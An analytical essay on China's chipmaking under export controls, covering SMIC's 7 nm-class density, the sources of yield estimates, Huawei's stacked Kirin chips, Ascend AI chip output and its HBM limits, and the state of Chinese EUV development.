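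TechInsights sells its density figures to subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner published theirs. Chip designers build circuits from rows of standard cells, so density depends mainly on cell height and the spacing of transistor gates along the row.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
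| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N5, Samsung SF4 | – | – | about 138 |

The figure for N+2 comes from scaling N+3's density by cell area, and the others are from Ahmad and Wagner. TSMC's N6 is a refined version of its 7 nm process. N+3 is 5 percent denser than N6 and about 18 percent less dense than N5. So five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei was building its best phone processor on a less dense process than the one it had used in 2020.

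These measurements would be weak evidence of what DUV can do if SMIC secretly had an EUV machine. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly worried in June 2026 that EUV technology had reached China (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). ASML categorically denied shipping an EUV machine there, or any component made specifically for one. The Kirin 9030 supports the denial. Cross-sections can't identify the light used to print the chip, but they show signs of quadruple patterning on its tightest layer, a technique that a fab with a working EUV machine would have little reason to use.

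### What "still at 7 nm" can mean

The description is fair on density. Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process, and Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also puts it in the 7 nm class. 3DTested places it between 7 nm and 5 nm. These sources roughly agree about the chip despite the different labels.

Wire spacing alone can give a misleading impression of how N+3 compares with 18A, Intel's most advanced process. N+3's wires are closer together, with a pitch of 32.5 nm compared with 36 nm in the processors Intel makes on 18A. But these wires only connect transistors inside a cell, and Intel doesn't need to pack them as tightly because it delivers power from the back of the chip. Ahmad and Wagner used the comparison in their headline and then called it cherry-picked.

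High density also does not guarantee high performance. In N+3, each transistor has only two fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry its current. Using fewer fins saves space but reduces the current a transistor can carry. TSMC offers N6 customers both two-fin transistors and faster three-fin ones, while the Kirin 9030 seems to contain only two-fin transistors.

The finished chip performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20 percent faster on integer arithmetic, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better design rather than SMIC's manufacturing. But the main core of Apple's M1, a chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, was also 57 percent faster than Huawei's at about the same power. If "7 nm" refers to a level of efficiency,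 there is a good case that SMIC is still at 7 nm.

How far China can go without EUV is also a question of how many advanced chips it can make. When reports of a 5 nm process appeared in early 2024, Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether Huawei and SMIC only wanted to show Beijing that it was possible. SMIC's N+3 process has since been used in phones on general sale, so it is more than a demonstration. But Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that China's advanced capacity was "very limited", according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). He added that advanced Chinese chipmaking still relied on DUV and that manufacturers were working towards EUV.

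### Where the cost and yield estimates come from

The Asia Society essay says SMIC's 5 nm-class process is 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with about a third of the yield. Analysts repeat these figures more often than any others. Fedasiuk and Torres gave the same cost range in April 2026, with yields "as low as 20 percent". The numbers seem to go back largely to a Financial Times story of February 6, 2024, almost two years before N+3 appeared in a phone.

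Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* reports that three people connected to Chinese chip designers told a newspaper that SMIC's prices were 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's for both 5 nm and 7 nm chips. The reported yield of less than a third of TSMC's was for 7 nm chips. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), a telecoms.com article from the same day, doubted the story's anonymous sources and suspected that they had an interest in how capable Chinese chipmaking appeared.

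Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the Korean firm Kiwoom Securities, forecast similar numbers for 5 nm in an article reproduced on SemiWiki. In March 2025 Wccftech reported Kiwoom's data, which it got from a tipster on social media. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) then repeated Wccftech's report. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a TechPowerUp article published the same day as TrendForce's. Somewhere in this chain, a price was reported as a cost, and a 7 nm yield as a 5 nm yield.

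SMIC's prices are a poor guide to its costs. It might charge extra because its Chinese customers have no other supplier, or charge too little because the state covers its losses. People who quote the two figures also tend to overlook that they multiply. If a wafer costs 40 to 50 percent more and yields a third as many working dies, each working die costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much.

The yield figure was also given without a die size, so it could describe a process in serious trouble or one that works fairly well. Park put TSMC's 5 nm yield at more than 90 percent, and a third of that is about 30 percent. If this applies to a phone processor of 140 mm², the formula implies 0.86 defects per cm², and a 665 mm² AI die would have a yield of 0.3 percent. Huawei could hardly run an AI chip business at that yield. If the 30 percent applies to the AI die instead, the formula implies 0.18 defects per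 cm², and the phone processor would have a yield of 78 percent.

Other yield estimates vary just as much. Engineers told Asia Times in February 2024 that SMIC might achieve yields of 50 percent at 7 nm and 30 to 40 percent at 5 nm, but thought 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. SemiAnalysis dismissed claims that N+2 had a 10 percent yield and called N+2 a true 7 nm process with good yields. In 2025 a tipster claimed a yield of 60 to 70 percent for 5 nm, but Wccftech advised its readers to be very skeptical of the claim.

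All of these estimates predate the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to face significant yield problems, but he was judging from the chip's structure. McGuire testified that SMIC's yields were improving. N+3 probably costs considerably more per working chip than N6 or N5, since SMIC uses more steps to reach a similar or lower density, but outsiders don't know how much more.

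### The next steps with DUV

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, predicted that SMIC could reach 5 nm with immersion scanners, as van Gerven recalls. Ahmad and Wagner describe how it might do so with a process they call N+4, which SMIC has not announced. N+4 would shrink the cell height from 228 to 198 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. This would reduce the area of a cell by 18 percent and raise density from 113.4 to 137.8 million transistors per mm², matching TSMC's N5.

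Each change is plausible on its own, since Intel has already used similar dimensions and layout tricks, but combining them would be difficult. The first layer of wiring that runs between cells would need a pitch of about 35 nm. That is too fine for double patterning, so the layer would have to move to quadruple patterning, which N+3's wiring needs only in its tightest layer. The layer between those two would probably need quadruple patterning as well, unless SMIC accepted less room for wiring. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, and to leave less margin for error.

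A further step, N+5, could reach 163.6 million transistors per mm² by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. Beyond N+5, Ahmad and Wagner think the returns from DUV become steadily less attractive. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests 3 nm chips made with DUV could be impractical because yields would fall further.

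The EUV ban does not impose a fixed limit at 7 nm. Spacer methods could in principle produce lines at a 19 nm pitch with an immersion scanner, much finer than anything in N+3. The ban makes each improvement slower and more expensive than the last, and it leaves SMIC with fewer good chips from each scanner. A teardown showing N5-level density would therefore not prove that the ban had failed. Supporters of the ban should worry more about evidence that SMIC can make large chips at that density cheaply and in large numbers.

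### Huawei's stacked chips

Huawei is also trying to improve its chips without printing finer lines. In 2026 it announced what it calls the tau scaling law, after the Greek letter engineers use for a delay. The idea is to reduce the time signals take to travel through a chip (Deng, 2026, *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*). Much of the delay and energy use in a modern processor comes from long wires. LogicFolding, Huawei's method for shortening them, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal can cross to the other die instead of travelling along a wire.

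The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in September 2026. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an examination by the video channel Geekerwan. The upper die does most of the computing and seems to be made on N+3. The lower die, apparently made on N+2, holds cache (fast memory for data in use) and connections to the rest of the phone. About 80,000 vertical wires carry power and signals up through the lower die and take up about 8 percent of its usable area.

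LogicFolding is less radical than its name suggests. Downing (2026) points out in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, and that AMD has sold processors with a separate cache die for years. Huawei goes further than AMD because each major block of the Kirin spans both dies, with caches directly beneath the circuits that use them. But Huawei seems to have done little so far on the more ambitious part of its plan, which is to divide the computing logic itself between layers.

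Huawei says that equivalent density rose from 155 million transistors per mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the Kirin 9050 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The first number is already 37 percent higher than Ahmad and Wagner's figure, so Huawei must be counting differently. The second seems to count the transistors in both dies over the area of one. If so, each layer averages 119 million per mm², fewer than in the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei would then have used about twice as much silicon per mm² of chip to fit in about 54 percent more transistors.

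The benefits still appear to be real. By Huawei's own figures, the new chip's graphics processor uses 58 percent less power at equal performance, and its main cores use 41 percent less. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) reports that the company also claims 42 percent better performance for its new folding phone. The investment firm Bernstein, cited by 凤凰网, called the chip an underrated breakthrough and estimated that it narrowed the gap with Apple from about four years to three.

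Bernstein named yield and heat as the remaining problems, and both are worse for AI chips. Each Kirin die measures about 121 mm², so at 0.3 defects per cm² about 70 percent of the dies work. If Huawei bonded untested dies, only 48 percent of the pairs would work. Testing each die beforehand avoids most of that loss, although the bonding can still fail. Two stacked AI dies of 665 mm² would be far more vulnerable to defects. They would also have to shed hundreds of watts of heat, compared with only a few for a phone processor.

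TSMC's customers can also stack dies, and they start with better ones. AMD's 2026 AI chip, the MI450X, combines a die made on N2, TSMC's 2 nm-class process, with a base die made on N3P, a version of its 3 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that this chip would reach 460 million transistors per mm² if AMD counted the transistors in both layers, as Huawei does. Huawei's roadmap targets 295 million in 2031, and Ahmad and Wagner think even that would require a third layer, some use of EUV or very aggressive DUV patterning.

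A stacked chip needs two dies instead of one, so LogicFolding also uses more wafers. Yu said that Huawei would use LogicFolding in more of its phones, and that phone processors and Ascend chips already compete for the same limited capacity. Unless SMIC expands, making more stacked phone chips will leave fewer wafers for AI chips.

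## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and may make 1.5 million in 2026, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's number. Printing their processors uses only a small part of China's lithography capacity. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be the tightest limit on production, so for now the EUV ban limits the quality of Chinese AI chips more than their number.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

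Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so analysts usually compare total computing power as well as the number of chips. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak operations per second divided by those of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, counts as about half an H100.

The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much combined computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

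Earlier forecasts varied more. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected output to collapse in 2026 because of a memory shortage. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimated a median and a high case, and also gave the US Commerce Department's much lower figure for 2025.

| Estimate of AI chips made by Huawei | Date | 2025 | 2026 |
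|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that appears to be SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei's computing power falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

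IAPS puts China's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American companies' output, and the American Enterprise Institute gives the same range for China's share of "US-led" capacity. Epoch's percentage is higher partly because it compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. Google's chips add a lot to the American total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 2 million H100-equivalents of them shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding Ascends with foreign-made HBM makes an even bigger difference, lowering Huawei's 2026 output to about half a percent of Nvidia's.

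Huawei's expectations are roughly in line with Epoch's estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion. That would be only $8,000 a chip, so either most of the chips are cheap models or the two forecasts cover different output.

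### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

Some press reports rate the Ascend 950 higher than Epoch does. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR, the more common version, between the H100 and the H200. The difference probably comes from the number format. The 950 does about 2 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which are easier to compute with, but only 1 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode but does almost 2 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers, so the 950 matches its speed only when using 4-bit numbers.

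Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times as many as Huawei's 950. The B300 has about twice the processor area, denser transistors, a better design and more power. EUV would help Huawei increase transistor density and, by improving yields, processor area, but it wouldn't improve the design.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory feeds data to the processor. The 950DT, the version with HBM, has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price, if Epoch's guess of $20,000 is right. The two chips would then offer about the same performance per dollar for work that depends mainly on bandwidth.

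Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, though Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Huawei's software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers.

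### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's output in 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese fabs can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. The Ascend 910B uses one such die and the 910C uses two.

According to the same article, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 2 million to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed during assembly, as Epoch assumes, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million to 2.8 million dies. It could therefore have built all the Ascends it shipped in those two years without any dies from SMIC.

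Huawei probably used some dies from its TSMC stock. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to last until about mid-2026, with SMIC supplying the rest of the dies. 3DTested cites a JP Morgan forecast that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese fabs in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C.

The year 2026 is a better test of China's own production because the TSMC dies are running out. Huawei has also switched to smaller dies, which suit a fab with many defects because each die is less likely to contain one. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of 665 mm². At a defect rate that leaves 20 percent of the larger dies working, about 38 percent of the smaller ones work.

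### What 90 scanners can print

In their report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres calculate how many wafers China could make with the roughly 90 immersion scanners it bought in 2024. They assume that each scanner runs every hour of the year at a speed of at least 275 wafers an hour. That gives 2.4 million passes per scanner, where a pass is one exposure of one wafer. They conclude that the 90 scanners could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers a year.

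At maximum speed, the 90 scanners could make 216 million exposures a year. By one count of lithography steps, each 7 nm wafer needs roughly 92 to 116 exposures with multi-patterning, so the scanners could print 1.9 million to 2.3 million wafers a year if they did every exposure. The number would be higher if dry scanners printed the coarse layers. But real machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers. If they averaged half the maximum speed, which is a round assumption, they could print about 1 million wafers a year.

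Huawei needs far fewer wafers. Its reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies, and about 78 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer.

| | 20% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Wafers needed for 1.6 million dies | 103,000 | 51,000 |
| Passes, at 116 per wafer | 11.9 million | 5.9 million |
| Scanners needed, at half the maximum speed | 10 | 5 |

Ten scanners would be enough even in the worse case, and China bought nine times that many in 2024. Epoch's estimate for 2026 implies more dies, about 3 million, but most are the smaller kind. At the same defect rates, they would need 54,000 to 96,000 wafers, nearly the same number as in the table.

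The number of scanners doesn't seem to limit how many AI chips Huawei can get, unless yields are far worse than anyone reports. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. At 60,000 wafers a month, making 1.6 million dies would use all of that capacity only if the yield fell below 3 percent.

Phone processors also use a lot of this capacity. If Huawei needs 30 million a year, another round assumption, making them would take roughly 94,000 wafers at the worse defect rate. Phone processors and AI chips together would then use little more than a quarter of SMIC's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint by Huawei's Richard Yu that China's advanced capacity is "very limited". JP Morgan's forecast also implies that Huawei gets fewer dies than SemiAnalysis thinks possible. SMIC may have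 less usable capacity than SemiAnalysis estimates, or it may lose more wafers than the yield figures suggest.

If so, the cause is more likely a shortage of other machines than of scanners. A fab's output is limited by its scarcest type of machine, and SMIC's most advanced fab can no longer buy American machines for the extra etching and deposition that multi-patterning requires. Nobody has published a count of the fab's etching and deposition machines like the one for scanners, so outsiders can't say how much this slows production. Huawei is building its own fabs, which would add to China's total output.

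### The shortage of memory

A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM as well as its two processor dies. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. About 7 million arrived in the month after the United States announced its HBM controls in December 2024, before companies had to comply.

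Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to be able to supply only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while SMIC could have made enough processors for more than 5 million. Beijing seems to have agreed that memory was the bottleneck, because in trade talks it reportedly asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services. It may also have thought that memory was the easier concession to get.

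The forecast was right about Chinese HBM but too pessimistic about the number of chips. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by memory source.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips avoid the shortage by using ordinary low-power memory like that in phones, or something close to it. Their bandwidth is lower as a result, at 1.6 terabytes a second in the 950PR compared with 4 in the 950DT. The 950PR is still useful for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. It is much less suitable for writing the answer, because the chip then has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

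The 910Cs account for nearly 40 percent of the year's computing power, and Huawei can't repeat that once the old stock is gone. The smuggling figures are especially speculative because Epoch assumes that unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors came from illegal HBM sales, then uses a guessed price to estimate how much memory was sold.

CXMT's HBM output should grow quickly. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers would share this supply. Using only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

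Epoch divides the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable HBM that each company has and the computing power that it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 Nvidia's advantage comes mostly from having more memory, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's processors matters almost as much. The 2028 figures depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which is still uncertain. Epoch also assumes that memory remains the limit on Huawei's output until then and doesn't test whether SMIC or the packaging companies would run short first. If they did, Huawei's output would be lower than estimated.

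### Packaging

Packaging may reduce output, but there is only weak evidence that it is the main limit. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience in assembling chips, and Epoch counts this as one of China's strengths. IAPS also says that Chinese packaging equipment has caught up for simpler uses.

Packaging becomes harder as packages get larger. One failure in a 910C wastes two processor dies and eight stacks of scarce memory. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, which would make each failure more expensive.

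### Which bans would reduce output

While memory limits production, an EUV machine would not give Huawei many more finished AI chips, but it would let SMIC make better ones, so Huawei could get more computing power from the same memory. EUV can also be used to make DRAM, but CXMT's immediate problem is turning DRAM into working HBM stacks. The ban on EUV machines therefore mainly affects the quality of China's AI chips for now, and Epoch's figures suggest that quality will matter more by 2028.

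The same evidence weakens the case for banning sales of new immersion scanners. If the machines bought in 2024 have many times the capacity needed to print Huawei's processors, stopping further sales won't reduce Huawei's output in the next year or two. Fedasiuk and Torres's proposal to stop servicing scanners is stronger because it affects machines already in China. But SMIC could give AI chips priority on the scanners that still worked, so most of China's scanners would have to fail before Huawei ran short of processors.

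A ban on new scanners might matter later. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China has enough HBM for Huawei to make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. With processors like those in the 950, that would take 48 million to 72 million dies, or about 590,000 to 1.4 million wafers at the defect rates used above. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 960,000 advanced wafers a year in 2027. Better chip designs would reduce the number of wafers needed, but at that scale SMIC would no longer have scanners to spare.

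Memory fabs need scanners too, and analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. However, HBM takes up only about 9 percent of its wafers in 2026. If CXMT couldn't buy more scanners, it could switch wafers from phone and computer memory to HBM, so a scanner ban would hurt Chinese consumer electronics before it hurt AI.

Restricting the equipment that turns DRAM into HBM would be a better way to reduce the number of chips soon. CXMT has not yet converted most of its production lines, and Patel and colleagues think well-targeted sanctions could slow the conversion "massively". The most important machines make the vertical connections through the stacked dies. American companies can't sell these to China freely, but Tokyo Electron can still sell the etching machines, according to Epoch AI. The MATCH Act would cover them. This evidence also counts against Paul Triolo's proposal to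 lift all controls on memory, because those controls now seem to reduce China's chip production more than any others.

CXMT prepared for such a ban by stockpiling several years' worth of tools in 2024, so this would take time to work as well.

### Chips from abroad

Chinese companies also import chips legally, smuggle them, and rent computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the total reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

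| Source | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, before the H200 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese companies' chips. Many of those contain TSMC's dies and Korean memory, so the row overstates what China can make by itself. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI models, came to almost the same total. The ranges are wide, so some of that agreement may be luck. The chips located in China are about 9 percent of ChinaTalk's world total, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI found in October 2026 from customs and production data.

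Few licensed H200s have reached mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten buyers. If each had received 10,000, the total would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, counting each H200 as one.

Nvidia's revenue is consistent with a number of that size. Its licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 were $2.4 billion, enough to pay for 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion at that price. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in another quarter or not at all, or Reuters's figure is too high. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had no current plans to ship more.

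**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents in known or alleged cases, mostly involving servers from Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000.

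The least certain number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's middle assumption is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent. Documents alone reveal little. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, traced 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million. Estimates also seem to be rising. CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, while Epoch's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would mean at least 1 million H100-equivalents if each draws 1.5 kilowatts.

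**Rented computing** is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and the least certain. The estimate depends heavily on one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, and on a multiplier to account for undiscovered data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That doubt seems too strong, because chips in a training run mainly need fast links to one another. The American rule of November 2026 may now reduce this supply.

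By these estimates, Huawei's 2026 production probably added more computing power inside China than the licensed H200s did, but decisions about imports could quickly change that. China would have lost about 290,000 H100-equivalents if a wider tool ban had cut Huawei's 2026 output by a third, while it would gain 600,000 if Beijing let in the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong.

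## How soon China can build its own lithography machines

Restrictions on lithography machines lose most of their force once Chinese companies can build comparable ones. The most detailed public forecast expects Chinese immersion DUV scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large scale only in the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV machines to reach commercial use towards 2040. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had an EUV prototype, and in July 2026 that a Shanghai company had begun producing immersion DUV scanners. Both the reports and the forecast can be right, because they mostly describe different stages of development.

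### From first light to commercial volume

Headlines about a Chinese EUV "breakthrough" can refer to any of four achievements. The first and easiest is producing light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The second is building a prototype that combines the light source with the optics and moving stages. The third is using that prototype to print a working chip. The fourth is production at commercial volume, which is much harder because a fab has to run many machines day and night and get enough good chips to justify the cost.

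ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first chips made with its machines went on sale 18 years later, in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* adds that ASML shipped sample machines to customers in 2006, so chipmakers had EUV machines for 13 years before they could sell chips made with them.

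### What makes an EUV scanner hard to build

The light source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. It has to run continuously without spattering too much tin on the nearby mirrors. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its light source had enough power, ran reliably and caused little contamination.

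An EUV machine needs a powerful light source to process wafers quickly, because its mirrors absorb most of the light. Even a very good EUV mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that strikes it. If the light bounces off about ten mirrors on its way to the wafer, only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) of it arrives.

The mirrors take months to make, according to Zeiss, their German manufacturer. Even with their experience, ASML and Zeiss needed more than eight years just to redesign the optics for the newest EUV line. Each of those optical systems has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce. The stage that carries the wafer must position it to within less than a nanometre, and Nikkei Asia reports that the stage checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second.

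An EUV fab also needs a suitable resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resists, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI. The forecast puts their market share at less than 1 percent even for the resists that DUV scanners use.

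The last stage of developing an EUV machine, as with any chipmaking tool, requires a fab running real wafers. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team", and TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep the project going. Canon and Nikon tried to develop EUV machines but never reached commercial production.

TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum system each took about ten years of research to get nearly ready for volume production. Engineers can work on all of them at once, but they can't finish the machine until the last one is ready.

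### The Shenzhen prototype

A team of former ASML engineers finished the Shenzhen machine in early 2025, according to two people who described the project to Reuters. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the team made the machine many times larger to get more power.

By December 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) says the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. So it has passed the first of the four stages and perhaps the second, depending on how strictly one defines a prototype.

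The machine's weakest part is its optics, because the team has struggled to get anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. An institute in Changchun made the machine operational by feeding the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, though some coverage treats them as the dates when China will have EUV. If ASML's history is any guide, commercial production would come many years later.

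Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed publicly that China is developing EUV machines. He told foreign journalists this on September 29, 2026, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). Yu did not say that Huawei was building one. Reuters' sources say the government runs the project, while Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved.

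### The 15-watt light source

In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai. The company says that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and that the source produces more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The sources in ASML's production machines produce about 600 watts.

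A 15-watt machine would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt machine to expose a wafer, because the wafer needs the same dose of light from either. If the 600-watt machine took 15 seconds, the 15-watt machine would take ten minutes and could print at most six wafers an hour. That might be enough for experiments but not for a commercial fab.

EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* reports that Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, though EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display. At the same efficiency, producing 600 watts of EUV light would require a 40-kilowatt laser and a way to handle far more heat and tin debris. Staff at the exhibition estimated that mass production of the light source, not a complete scanner, was three to five years away.

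Other Chinese laboratories report better results. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. Its light source combines a laser with a high-voltage electrical discharge, which wears the electrodes less than older discharge sources do. TrendForce (2025) cites a Chinese commentator who says this method still has difficulty matching the performance and reliability of ASML's.

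A team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, has developed a light source closer to ASML's design. It turns 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with about 5.5 percent in a commercial machine. China's best light sources therefore seem to have at least a tenth of the power of ASML's and at least half the efficiency, but no team is known to have achieved both in one source or kept such a source running for months.

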